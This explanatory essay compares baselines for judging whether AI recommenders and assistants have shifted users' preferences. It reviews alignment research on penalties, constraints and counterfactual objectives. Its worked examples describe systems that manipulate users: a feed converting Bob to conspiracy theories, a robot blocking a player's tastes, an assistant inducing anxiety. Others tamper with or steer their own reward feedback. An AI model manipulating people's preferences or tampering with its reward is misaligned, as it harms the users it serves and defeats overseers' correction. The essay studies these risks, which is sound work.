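# Choosing the no-influence baseline for judging how AI changes people's preferences

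## Influence compared with what?

AI systems that people use every day can change what those people want. A recommender system, which picks the posts, videos or products a user sees, affects users' interests through those choices. A chatbot that someone talks to for months may shift their opinions or habits. Some of these changes are welcome, as when someone takes on a human or AI tutor because they want to change. Others are a standing concern in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human preferences. Designers increasingly train recommender systems to keep users engaged over a long period. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues argued in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that such a system can score better by shifting its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

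Finding out whether an AI system has influenced a user's preferences, or building one that won't, requires comparing those preferences with a no-influence baseline. This baseline is the set of preferences, or the course of preferences over time, that counts as unaffected by the system.

### A feed and its user

Suppose someone with a moderate interest in politics starts using a news feed, and some weeks later she is reading more about politics. The feed showed her political stories all along, so it may have caused the change. But an election was also coming and her friends were arguing about it. Without the feed, she might still have started reading more about politics, possibly even more than she does now.

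An invented example puts numbers on this. Let p be the user's interest in politics, between 0 and 1, and let x be the share of politics in what the feed shows. Her interest starts at p = 0.50, and at each step it moves as follows:

new p = p + 0.1(0.8 − p) + 0.2(x − p)

The term 0.1(0.8 − p) represents the rest of her life, which pulls her interest towards 0.8 and closes a tenth of the gap each time. The term 0.2(x − p) represents the feed, which pulls her interest towards whatever mix it shows. This term is absent when there is no feed. The feed being judged always shows x = 0.5. The numbers are illustrative.

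At the first step, p equals x, so the feed has no pull and the rest of life moves p to 0.53. At the second step, the rest of life adds 0.027 and the feed subtracts 0.006, so p becomes 0.551. After ten steps, p is 0.597, close to 0.6, where the two pulls cancel.

Her interest in politics rose by 0.097 while she used the feed, but the feed did not push it upwards at any step. Over all ten steps, the feed contributed −0.135 and everything else in her life contributed +0.232.

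The push from the rest of life is larger when p is low, and the feed kept p low, so part of the +0.232 exists only because of the feed. We therefore can't conclude that the feed lowered her interest by 0.135. The sum of the pushes accurately records what happened, but to find the feed's effect we also need the path p would have taken under a specified alternative to this feed.

Experiments with real users face the same difficulty. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US-based users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved political opinion in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had little effect on users' views, according to Nature Asia's summary of the results. The algorithm's measured effect on opinion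 therefore depends on which feed the user started with. Both comparisons are between X feeds, so neither shows what opinions the same people would have held had they never opened X.

The reference point matters just as much for chatbots. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compared changes in belief against a group who used flip cards, with no AI involved. On health topics, people who talked to a model not explicitly steered towards manipulation were less likely to strengthen their belief than people who used the cards. Many of the people who talked to the model may still have become more convinced, so the result does not show that the model weakened anyone's belief.

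### Defining influence

A policy is the rule an AI system uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed. For a feed, the action is the next batch of stories. A preference trajectory is the sequence of preferences a person has over time, which in the example is the series of values of p from 0.50 to 0.597. A reward function represents a person's preferences by assigning a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that person considers better.

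Designers usually choose one reward function and train the system to maximize its total reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped the assumption that the reward function stays fixed. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice, in which each action leads to a new state of the world and earns a reward. They then added a variable θ for the person's state of mind. The system's actions can change θ along with the rest of the world, and each value of θ has its own reward function. The same story in a user's feed can therefore earn a high reward under her current θ and a low one under the θ she had in spring.

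To say that a system influenced someone, the authors point out, one must first answer the question "relative to what?" Their own answer is an inaction policy, which at every step takes an action that amounts to doing nothing. If the system followed that policy, the person's preferences would still change, and chance would play a part in how. The result is a probability distribution over preference trajectories, which they call the natural reward evolution. Write ξ for a preference trajectory, π for the system's policy and π₀ for the inaction policy. Then π influences the person if

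P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | π₀)

that is, if the trajectories she may follow under π, or their probabilities, differ from those under inaction. In the feed example there is no chance, so each distribution is a single path and one simply compares path with path.

This test has no threshold, so even the slightest difference counts as influence. It compares the whole trajectory rather than just the endpoint, so a feed has influenced the user if it brings her to the same interest in politics a month earlier than she would have reached it otherwise. The definition doesn't imply harm or intent. Carroll and colleagues observe that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build educational assistants and therapy chatbots.

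How much counts as influence also depends on what θ includes. The paper lets it cover anything that affects how a person evaluates outcomes, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, because current methods for learning a reward function from human feedback cannot tell these apart. But under this broad definition, a system that serves someone breakfast has influenced her preferences, because she no longer wants breakfast. The paper grants that hunger and mere changes of belief should probably not count, and leaves it to whoever applies the framework to separate them out. Two people could therefore agree on the baseline and still disagree about whether there was any influence, because one counts a corrected belief as a changed preference and the other does not.

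### When an objective creates an incentive

So far the definition applies to a policy that a system already has. But designers usually choose an objective, and training then finds a policy that scores well on it. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. The condition covers every optimal policy because if even one left the natural evolution of the person's preferences alone, the designers could use that one without lowering the score.

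In the paper's example, an AI system can either expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes such material and would score the first exposure at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at +100. Suppose the system's objective is to maximise the sum of Bob's scores as he gives them. Exposing him yields a total of −100 over one step but +100 over three, and for any horizon longer than two steps the optimal policy is to expose him every time. The objective therefore creates an incentive to make Bob a conspiracy theorist when he did not want to become one, even though maximising a person's satisfaction as he experiences it sounds reasonable.

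In Bob's case, the system earns the extra score by changing his preferences, but the definition does not require this. Suppose that designers reward a system only for acting as randomly as possible. Its random actions will still sometimes expose Bob to conspiracy theories, so his preferences will evolve differently than under inaction, and by the definition the system has an incentive to influence him. Everitt and colleagues described an older and narrower concept in 2021, the instrumental control incentive, or control incentive for short. A system has a control incentive over a variable when it can change that variable as a means to a higher score. The random system has no control incentive over Bob's preferences, because changing them does not raise its score.

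Carroll and colleagues prefer the broad definition because side effects are not reliably milder than effects that raise the score. They cite a simulated recommender system by Farquhar and colleagues in which one cannot count on side effects to be harmless. That is a good reason to keep track of side effects, but calling what the random system has an "incentive" stretches the word. The broad definition identifies objectives for which successful training comes with a change in the person. To tell whether a more capable system would push harder in the same direction, one needs the narrower notion as well.

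### Building the baseline into the objective

Designers can use a baseline to judge a system after the fact, but they can also write it into the system's objective. There are three ways to do this, and they lead to rather different systems. In the formulas below, R is the total score of all events, each judged by the preferences the person has at that moment. R_base is the total score of the same events judged by the baseline preferences, and E is the expected value.

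**As a penalty.** The system loses points in proportion to the distance D between the person's actual preferences and the baseline:

maximise E[R] − λ·D(actual, baseline)

The number λ sets the penalty for each unit of distance. A large enough gain in score can outweigh this penalty.

The result then depends on how one measures D. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) take the person's average preferences under the system's policy and under a reference policy, measure the gap between them at each moment, and add up the gaps over time. (They cap this total with an "influence budget" rather than penalizing it, but the same sum would serve as a penalty.) This measure misses changes that leave the average the same. Suppose that a user's interest in politics would stay at 0.5 under the reference policy, while under the feed it goes either to 0 or to 1 with equal chance. The average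 is 0.5 in both cases, so the measured gap is zero, although the feed is certain to change her interest a great deal. Under the definition of Carroll and colleagues, which compares whole distributions, this is influence. Kanwal and Tran also cap the gap at each moment, and they describe this as a limit on the speed of change. As written, the cap limits how far she may be from the baseline at any one time, so even a slow drift will eventually reach it.

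In their 2022 paper on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues measured distance differently. They compared how much the user values the items she picked from the system's recommendations under her current preferences with how much she would have valued them under the baseline preferences. Their D is the first value minus the second, summed over time. D is an odd distance because it can be zero or negative even when her preferences have changed a great deal, since her baseline self might have liked the items as much or more. D measures how much of her present satisfaction depends on her having changed.

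**As the preferences that do the scoring.** Here the designers leave the person's actual preferences out of the objective and judge every outcome by the baseline:

maximise E[R_base]

The thought is that a system gains nothing by winning her over if her new opinions do not count. The two approaches are closer than they look. Put the 2022 distance, which is the expected value of R − R_base, into the penalty formula, and it becomes

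E[R] − λ·E[R − R_base] = (1 − λ)·E[R] + λ·E[R_base]

With this measure of distance, adding a penalty amounts to blending current and baseline preferences, and at λ = 1 only the baseline preferences are left. Carroll and colleagues used an objective of this form for training. It is a weighted sum of the user's engagement as judged by her current preferences and by her preferences under two baselines, and their experiments gave all three equal weight.

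Scoring a system by the baseline does not stop it from influencing people. Suppose designers score the feed in the example by how well its mix of stories fits the user's initial interest. The best policy is then to always show x = 0.5. The feed being judged already does this, and it lowers her interest from the second step onwards.

**As a constraint.** The designers allow only those policies under which the person's preferences follow the baseline trajectory, and look for the best score among them:

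maximise E[R] subject to P(ξ | π) = P(ξ | baseline)

If the baseline is inaction, this rules out influence by definition, even when influence would raise the score. But very few policies may qualify. In the feed example, if the baseline is the path her preferences would take without any feed, the feed's term in the equation must be zero at every step. The only feed that qualifies shows exactly as much politics as she currently wants, x = p, and adjusts as she changes. A system can affect real people in many more ways, so the only permitted policies may be doing nothing or something close to it.

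### Four candidates

None of these formulas can be put to work until somebody fills in the baseline, and there are four main candidates.

- The starting-preference baseline is the person's preferences when the interaction began, held fixed.
- The no-action baseline is the preference trajectory that would follow if the system were present but did nothing, and it is the one in the definitions above.
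- A random-policy or trusted-policy baseline is the trajectory that would follow if the system chose its actions at random, or if it followed a specified policy that the designers accept as safe.
- The absent-system baseline is the trajectory in a world where the system does not exist and people use whatever would replace it.

The no-action and absent-system baselines are different, though they can sound alike. Under the no-action baseline, an app stays on the user's phone and shows her an empty page, whereas if the app had never existed, she would probably be reading a newspaper or some other app.

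Only the starting preferences can be observed directly in the person, by asking her before she begins. The other baselines are trajectories that did not happen, so they have to be estimated. Designers use a model of how users change, as Carroll and colleagues did in 2022 with a model trained on records of past interactions. Experimenters use a second group of people.

Researchers have not agreed on one of the four. Studies of how social media algorithms amplify content most often use a reverse chronological feed as the comparison, but Carroll and colleagues also list studies that compared a platform's algorithm with other recommender systems, random recommendations, or no platform. Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave the reference policy open. They suggest that it may be minimal intervention in some settings, while the right comparison for an educational system may be a human tutor.

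The choice of baseline matters more because it can change the direction of an effect, not just its size. In the feed example, the user is more interested in politics than she was at the start, but less interested than she would have been without the feed.

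## The user's preferences at the start

The simplest baseline is to ask the user what she wants before she begins, and to hold on to her answer. For the feed in the example, designers would record p = 0.50 on the first day and go on using 0.50 however her interest in politics develops. Write θ₀ for her state of mind on that day. The objective is then

maximise E[Σ R_θ₀(event)]

where the sum runs over everything that happens while she uses the system, including events months later.

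This baseline can be measured with a survey or a record of the user's early choices, without estimating a counterfactual (a course of events that never happened). It also removes an obvious way for a system to raise its score. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, each exposure lowers the score by 100 points whatever he later thinks of it, so the system gains nothing by converting him and the best policy is to leave him alone.

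Designers may already be using something close to this objective without having chosen it. In reward modelling, they train a model to predict how people would rate an AI system's behaviour, then train the system to score well on those predictions. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this procedure can be read as recording people's preferences at a single date and then optimising for them as though they would never change. In their hypothetical example, the designers of a therapy chatbot fit the reward model to a man who currently endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he was bound to question them later.

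### Scoring by the start, or penalising change

When designers score a feed by the user's initial interest in politics, the feed always shows x = 0.5, and her interest still rises to about 0.6.

Now suppose they penalise any distance between p and 0.50, and penalise it heavily. To hold p still, the feed has to cancel the pull from the rest of her life:

0.1(0.8 − 0.5) + 0.2(x − 0.5) = 0, so x = 0.35

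The feed now shows her less politics than she wanted even on the first day, just to stop her from becoming more interested. This is lock-in, behaviour that keeps a person's preferences as they were at the start even when they would have changed without the AI's influence. Researchers who study side-effect penalties call the general problem interference. The term "lock-in" comes from debates about whether advanced AI could fix the values of a whole society in place, but Carroll and colleagues apply it to one person over the course of an interaction.

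In a simulation for their 2022 work on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues based part of the score on users' starting preferences. They called these preferences a "very crude" first proposal for what counts as a safe course of preferences, and warned that nobody wants a system that actively tries to keep users' preferences static.

### How lock-in arises without a penalty

Lock-in can occur even when designers don't penalize change. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system arrives. In the model, he would go back to his old self as soon as the system did nothing for one step. But his starting preferences give +100 to each exposure, so the best policy is to expose him every time, and he never goes back. If he lost his conspiracy beliefs by chance, the system would expose him again, against his current wishes. The same objective protected him in the earlier version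 of the example, where the only difference was what he believed at the start.

In Bob's case, the exposures themselves earn the points. The cooking game that Carroll and colleagues describe works differently, because there the system gains by preventing a change in what the person will do next. They adapt Overcooked, a video game in which a human and a robot make soup together. Each soup takes three onions, which somebody has to put into a pot, and one plate, on which somebody has to carry the soup to the counter. A finished dish earns 25 points. The human player also has tastes about the work, which a number θ between 0 and 1 represents:

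reward = points scored + θ per onion she delivers + (1 − θ) per plate she delivers

Doing a job makes her like it more. Delivering an onion moves θ halfway to 1, and delivering a plate moves it halfway to 0.

The user begins at θ = 0, so she enjoys carrying plates and gets nothing from onions. She wanders into a corner of the kitchen, finds nothing to do and turns back. On the way, she could pick up an onion and drop it into a pot, which would take hardly any time and would help the score. If she did, θ would jump to 0.5, and she would become more interested in onions and want a larger share of the onion work. But the robot's objective still uses θ = 0, under which each plate she delivers is worth a point and each onion is worth nothing. The robot therefore has a reason to stand between her and the pot, or to keep her from picking up the onion.

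She loses by this, because she could have come to enjoy the game more than she does. If she does all the work on a dish herself, it is worth 26 by her starting preferences, 27 at θ = 0.5 and 28 at θ = 1.

The cooking game is a thought experiment, and its scoring limits how often the robot would block her. Each dish needs only one plate, so keeping her on plates gains at most one extra point per dish, while each dish they fail to finish loses them at least 25. The robot therefore gains by blocking her only if the pair can still finish as many dishes.

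Still, the robot in the kitchen example has a control incentive over the player's tastes, even though its objective doesn't include her current ones. Her tastes affect how she acts, and the robot's score depends on her actions. This is a gap in the case for this baseline, which rested on the hope that a system would have no reason to change preferences that don't enter its score.

### Derek, who wanted to be a poet

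The next case has the opposite problem. Carroll and colleagues adapt it from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he does not pursue this ambition on his own. His AI assistant could motivate him to pursue it, but once he lived as a poet, he would hate it.

By Derek's starting preferences, the assistant should talk him into poetry and keep encouraging him for as long as the interaction lasts. By the preferences he has once persuaded, every step of this life scores −10. Changing that score to −10,000 would not change the assistant's best policy, because his later preferences never enter the objective. Optimising for starting preferences can therefore be arbitrarily bad by the person's own later standards. Acting on Derek's starting preferences also causes him to lose them.

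One could defend the assistant by pointing out that Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and perhaps an ambition held on those terms should outweigh later regret. The paper claims only that it seems undesirable to lead someone into constant dissatisfaction for the sake of a goal he no longer has. It doesn't claim that satisfaction from moment to moment is the right standard, and Bob's conversion is its main example against that standard.

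Two other examples do not depend on an unusual ambition. In one, which the authors call implausible, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant can get him to drink two only by making him aim for three, so it makes him anxious about dehydration. He would have been content with two units under his original preferences, but now he is anxious and still short of his target, and he scores the result at −5.

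In the other, more familiar example, users at first respond well to clickbait and then become disillusioned with the quality of what they see. If we score content by their initial preferences, clickbait remains the best thing to show them at every step, because the score doesn't account for their later dislike of it.

### Which day counts as the start?

Designers also have to choose whether to record the starting preferences when the person first uses the system, at the beginning of each session, or whenever they retrain the model. A record from first use has the longest time to go out of date. A later record includes any changes the system has already made to the user's preferences, so those changes are counted as her own.

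Suppose the designers of the feed first measure their user's interest in politics after ten steps, when p is 0.597. With the same feed, her interest never rises above 0.6, so it stays within 0.003 of that baseline. By this measure the feed has almost no influence on her, even though her friends and the election are still pulling her interest towards 0.8 and only the feed is holding it down.

In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues work out what happens if the starting date moves forward at every step, so that the system always plans by the person's current preferences. This helps people whom the system has made unhappy, but not people it has taught to like what they get. The assistant still talks Derek into poetry, but stops encouraging him once he dislikes it. Likewise, a recommender that shows clickbait switches to news once users are disillusioned. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist,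 the system keeps him one. Retraining a reward model every few months has the same weakness, because Bob may ask for more of the same when the designers ask him again.

The setting in which someone expresses a preference matters as well as the date. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested personal assistants with different kinds of memory. One user wanted to take tasks one at a time in her private life but wanted them organised for her at work. An assistant with a memory file usually applied her private preference at work too. The file helped assistants keep up with changes over time, but in 26.9% of the pairs that tested two contexts, the assistant applied the preference from one context to the other.

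### Stale preferences in AI assistants

An assistant that keeps using a user's stored preferences after they have changed is in effect applying a starting-preference baseline that nobody chose. Some tests of assistants also treat the starting preference as the correct one. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) scored language models on whether their answers respected a preference the user had stated earlier in the conversation. Accuracy fell as conversations grew longer, and reminding the model of the user's stated preferences helped. But the users in this test never change their minds, so it cannot distinguish an assistant that updates when a user's preferences change from one that keeps using the first preference she stated.

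*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) contains six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Sometimes a life event changes a user's preference, and the user mentions the event but not the new preference. For example, one user prefers Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, then prefers direct frameworks. Each of the 4,245 test questions has five possible replies. If the relevant preference has changed, one of the wrong replies matches the old preference.

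Across 25 models, accuracy averaged 27.9% on preferences that had stayed the same and 25.1% on those that had changed. When models got a changed preference wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if they had spread their errors evenly.

These effects are small, and the excess of outdated replies comes mostly from one of the three batches of conversations, each written by a different language model. On the questions from OpenAI's o3, the outdated reply made up 38.2% of the errors. In the other two batches it made up 25.7% and 24.6%, about the rate expected by chance. The gap in accuracy is more consistent, between 2.5 and 2.9 points in all three.

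Li and colleagues found clearer evidence in a further test on 200 questions, in which they gave two of the newest models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, only the conversations that bore on the change. Astra chose the right reply 27% of the time and the outdated one 38% of the time. Argon chose the right reply 58% of the time and the outdated one 23.5% of the time. Adding one sentence in which the user stated her new preference raised accuracy by 22 points for Astra and 11 for Argon. Both models could often use a new preference when the user stated it, but failed to infer it from what had happened to her. People could mostly infer it. When three annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority picked the intended new preference in 86.7% of 60 cases.

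The researchers also had the same two models write memory notes on the user and then answer from those notes. Although the models were told to record any preference that had changed, accuracy dropped to 21.5% for Astra and 42% for Argon.

The benchmark shows assistants acting on outdated preferences, but it can't measure lock-in, which would mean that this behavior keeps real people from changing. Its simulated users change because of events in their lives and do not react to the assistant's replies.

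Updating the record is also risky, because a new entry may come from someone who has tampered with the assistant's memory. *CAPTURE* (2026) presents a system for telling such tampering from real changes in preference. The system's advantage shrank when its developers tested it outside the data they had generated, on HorizonBench and on the histories of forty real participants. A record that nobody can alter after the first day avoids this problem, but it goes out of date.

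### When the starting preferences are good enough

Starting preferences make a reasonable baseline when the person has little time or reason to change them. Someone who spends ten minutes booking a train with an assistant will almost certainly want the same things from the journey afterwards as before. With so little change to explain, starting preferences are the most convenient baseline because they require no counterfactual.

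The user's starting preferences are a less safe baseline over a few weeks. Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks to set how often their simulated users' preferences change. Participants named a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again afterwards. In 17.5% of the 470 cases in the main estimate, between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. With a threshold of one point, the figure was 69.6%.

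Some of that movement is probably noise, since people rarely give the same ratings twice. The estimate also leaves out planned experiences that fell through, so it doesn't show how much ratings move when nothing happens. The participants were nearly all under 40, and most worked in data annotation or AI training. Even so, a record of someone's preferences can apparently go out of date within two weeks, without any AI system trying to change them.

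Sometimes a user asks for her starting preferences to prevail. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. Carroll and colleagues leave open which Alice the assistant should obey. But her earlier preferences have a claim that Bob's lack, because she foresaw that she might change and asked for help against it, while the designers in Bob's case just happened to ask him on a particular day.

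## How preferences would develop if the system did nothing

People's preferences can change within weeks without any influence from an AI system, and a baseline fixed on the first day doesn't account for these changes. The no-action baseline includes them because it is what the user would want by now if the system had been there all along and had done nothing.

To estimate how a person's preferences would develop if the system did nothing, researchers need a model of how the person's state of mind changes from one step to the next, depending on what the system does. They start the model from the person's state of mind on the first day, set the system's action to "do nothing" at every step, and record the resulting preferences. If chance plays a part, they repeat the simulation many times and count how often each state of mind occurs at each step.

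In the feed example, doing nothing could mean showing an empty page. The feed's term then drops out of the equation, and only the rest of the user's life affects her interest in politics. Her interest rises from 0.50 to 0.53 after one step, 0.557 after two, and 0.695 after ten, compared with 0.597 after ten steps with the feed. The feed therefore lowered her interest by 0.098 relative to this baseline.

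The simulation's accuracy depends on the model behind it. Carroll and colleagues sketch a way to learn such a model from many people, by inferring what people in each state of mind prefer and tracking how they move between states. This assumes that people in the same state of mind change in the same way, and that the data cover every kind of step the simulation needs. The second assumption is hard to meet for this baseline, because a company's records will contain few cases where someone opened the app and it did nothing.

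### Scoring by the preferences the person would have had

Of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare, three rely on the no-action baseline. The simplest, which can be called natural-preference scoring, lets the person's undisturbed self do the judging:

maximise E[Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π₀) · R_θ(event at step t)]

Here π₀ is the inaction policy, and P(θₜ = θ | π₀) is the probability that the person would be in state of mind θ at step t if the system did nothing. The formula scores what happens at that step from the viewpoint of each possible state of mind and weights each score by the probability of that state, without using the person's actual state of mind.

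As before, Bob rates each exposure at −100 before he is converted and +100 afterward. He also rates each step at which the system leaves him alone, at 10 before conversion and −100 afterward. Without the system he would stay unconverted, so this baseline uses his unconverted ratings at every step. Three steps of inaction score 30 and three exposures score −300, so the best policy is to leave him alone.

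If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system arrives, one step of inaction would bring him back to his old self. We therefore evaluate the first step using his preferences as a conspiracy theorist and the later steps using the preferences he would have returned to. The best policy is to expose him once and then stop, which earns 100 + 10 + 10 = 120 over three steps, compared with −80 for doing nothing throughout. This delays his recovery by only one step, whereas using his starting preferences for every step would have led the system to keep him a conspiracy theorist for good.

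But natural-preference scoring can also reward converting someone who would probably have been fine. Suppose Bob's friends talk about conspiracy theories, so that even without the system he would have a 40% chance of believing them by a certain step. The two actions at that step then score as follows:

- Exposing him: 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = −20
- Leaving him alone: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34

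The system scores higher by exposing him, and the exposure is certain to make him a conspiracy theorist. With these ratings, exposure scores higher whenever the chance that he would become one without the system's influence is above roughly 35%. His conversion adds nothing to the score, because his actual preferences don't count. It is a side effect of choosing what he would prefer if he had become a conspiracy theorist without the system's influence.

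If a person's preferences would not change under inaction, her natural preferences are her starting preferences, and scoring by either gives the same result. Natural-preference scoring therefore shares the problem that starting-preference scoring has with clickbait. Users who never saw clickbait would not become disillusioned with it, so the objective recommends it at every step.

### Allowing only policies that leave the trajectory unchanged

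Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter alternative, which uses the no-action baseline as a constraint. The system maximises the person's satisfaction as she experiences it, but only with policies that leave her natural trajectory unchanged:

maximise E[Σₜ R_θₜ(event at step t)] subject to P(ξ | π) = P(ξ | π₀)

Here θₜ is her actual state of mind at step t. Without the constraint, this is the objective that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. With it, the system may not expose him, because any exposure changes his state of mind at the next step. (An exposure at the very last step would slip through, since no later state of mind is left to compare. It would cost 100 points, though, so the system would not choose it.)

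In most of the paper's examples, inaction is the only optimal policy under this objective. This is partly because the examples are small. Bob's system has two actions, and one of them changes his preferences. A real assistant can do many things that barely affect anyone's preferences, such as converting a file to another format.

The other reason is the equals sign, which allows no influence. Designers of a real system would have to allow some influence and decide how much.

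The constraint also applies to changes for the better. If Bob has a 40% chance of falling for conspiracy theories on his own, the system is not allowed to lower that chance to 20% by showing him a good rebuttal.

### Giving every version of the person a veto

The third objective allows influence, provided that nobody the person could become would object. Write EU_θ(π) for the total score that the person in state of mind θ would give to everything that happens under policy π. A policy passes if

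EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ

A state of mind is reachable if some policy could bring it about. Carroll and colleagues call a policy "unambiguously desirable" if it passes the test. Of these policies, they keep the Pareto efficient ones, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person and at least as good for the others.

Over three steps with k exposures, Bob's unexposed self scores the whole course of events at 30 − 110k, and his exposed self scores it at −300 + 200k. Even one exposure leaves the unexposed Bob worse off than inaction would, so he vetoes any course that includes one, and only inaction passes. The exposed Bob gives inaction −300, his lowest possible score, but he can't block it because a veto only returns the system to inaction.

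The rule can permit influence when the selves agree. A student who wants to learn French and is later glad she did would approve of her tutor's lessons both before and after them. But every reachable self must agree, including selves that no sensible policy would produce. If the tutor could also have taught her so badly that she came to hate languages, the self who hates languages could veto the good lessons. More capable systems can bring about more states of mind, so more possible selves could object.

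Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policy under each objective for several examples:

| Example | Natural-preference scoring | Unchanged trajectory | Veto for every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, not yet exposed | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Derek, who wants to be a poet | Talk him into poetry | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| User who may be shown clickbait | Show clickbait | Show news | Show news |
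| Man who drinks too little water | Make him anxious | Leave him alone | Make him anxious |

The last entry is surprising. The man drinks his two units of water a day only if the assistant frightens him into aiming for three. Every version of him would rather drink two units than one, so none of them vetoes this. Yet he rates his situation at −1 beforehand and at −5 once he is anxious. The rule doesn't register the loss because it never compares one version's score with another's. Under the rule, the anxious man compares only being anxious with two units and being anxious with one, and he prefers two.

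### Learning what people would have said

Two papers on a different problem arrived at something close to natural-preference scoring. Some systems learn their goal from human feedback while already acting on it, and they can score better by steering that feedback. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer. Becoming a banker will earn 10 points and becoming a doctor 1. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask.

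They explain their remedy with an envelope. If we tell a system to maximise whatever reward function is in the envelope an hour from now, it can write one itself and put it in. If we instead tell it to maximise the reward function that people would have put there had they never switched the system on, it gains nothing by writing its own, because that is no evidence of what people would have written.

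The general version replaces "never switched on" with any default policy π:

P(R | μ) = Σₕ P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h)

For each possible world μ, we take the histories h that would occur if the system followed the policy π, and work out which reward function R the system would have learned from each. The result depends on the world and on π, but not on what the system actually does.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this with a robot in a small grid. The robot should collect money if it is meant to be a banker, or a stethoscope if it is meant to be a doctor. A parent stands on either side of it, with the father nearer, and every move lowers its reward by 0.1. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual robot's goal is whichever career she would name. The ordinary robot's goal is whichever career the first parent it reaches names, and it treats both careers as equally likely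 to be right until it has asked.

When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary robot avoids asking them and goes straight for the money, because a 50% chance of 10 points has a higher expected value than a certain 1 point. It earns 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the mother's standard. The counterfactual robot acts on what the mother would say, so it fetches the stethoscope and earns 0.9. In another version, the parents' answers are independent, and each is equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor". The ordinary robot asks the father because he is closer, and it averages 2.45 by the mother's standard. The counterfactual robot makes the longer trip to ask the mother and averages 5.0.

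The ordinary robot's refusal to ask is a failure because it knew what both parents would say. The second result is weaker evidence for the remedy. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct because the default policy leads to her. If it had led to the father, the same rule would have made his answer correct. A counterfactual goal stops the system from choosing whose answer counts, but someone still has to make that choice when setting the default policy.

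*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to agents that can alter their own reward function. Its example agent moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. The agent's reward function wrongly favours rocks, and the user will correct this if the agent visits. An ordinary agent can get the most reward by changing its reward function to count both rocks and diamonds, and collecting both. The counterfactual agent instead predicts what its reward function would be if it had followed a fixed safe policy, which here means going to the user and staying there. It concludes that the user would have asked for diamonds, and collects diamonds.

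Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about how the reward function and the world affect each other, this agent can have only one reason to interfere with its actual reward function, which is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. That usually means learning more about what the user would have wanted, but they point out that an agent could also do this by forcefully interrogating her.

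They also name a drawback that matters more when preferences change. The agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. Suppose someone asks her assistant to find articles about factory farming, reads them, and becomes a vegetarian. If she would never have read them without the assistant, a system that scores its actions this way keeps planning dinners with meat. It disregards her new preference because it helped bring about the change, even though she asked for the articles.

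*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats both proposals as special cases of one method. The method separates out the "delicate" parts of the world, such as a user's preferences, for which a good reward is hard to specify and deliberate harm is easy. The system then scores each action as though the delicate parts had developed as they would after a default action. This removes the system's incentive to control those parts, but its actions can still influence them.

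In a simulated recommender system built by Farquhar and colleagues, users grow more interested in whatever they see. Removing the system's incentive to change users' preferences slowed the change but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its unintended effects are also unlikely to do harm.

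### What counts as doing nothing?

Designers can use this baseline only if they know what counts as inaction. Bob's example includes a "do nothing" action, but real products seldom have one. Even the clickbait example lacks one, since the system can only show news or clickbait. Carroll and colleagues count showing news as inaction because a site that ranks posts by upvotes would show news by default, but they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

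For a feed, the choice of baseline can determine whether the feed has any influence. The feed in the example always shows 50% politics. Measured against an empty page, its influence after ten steps was −0.098. But "doing nothing" could also mean leaving the first day's page in place. That page is also 50% politics, so the baseline would match what happened and the influence would be zero. Or it could mean showing posts unranked, in the order they arrive. If 70% of those posts were about politics, the user's interest would have reached 0.727, and the feed's influence would be −0.130.

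A chatbot has no neutral way to do nothing, because someone has written to it and is waiting for a reply. It could send nothing, a fixed sentence saying that it can't help, or a bland acknowledgement. But a person who has just written about a death in the family may feel rebuffed by silence, and someone who asks whether a rumour is true may take a refusal as a sign that it is. If designers still choose the fixed refusal as the baseline, and count beliefs as part of a person's state of mind, almost every useful answer counts as influence.

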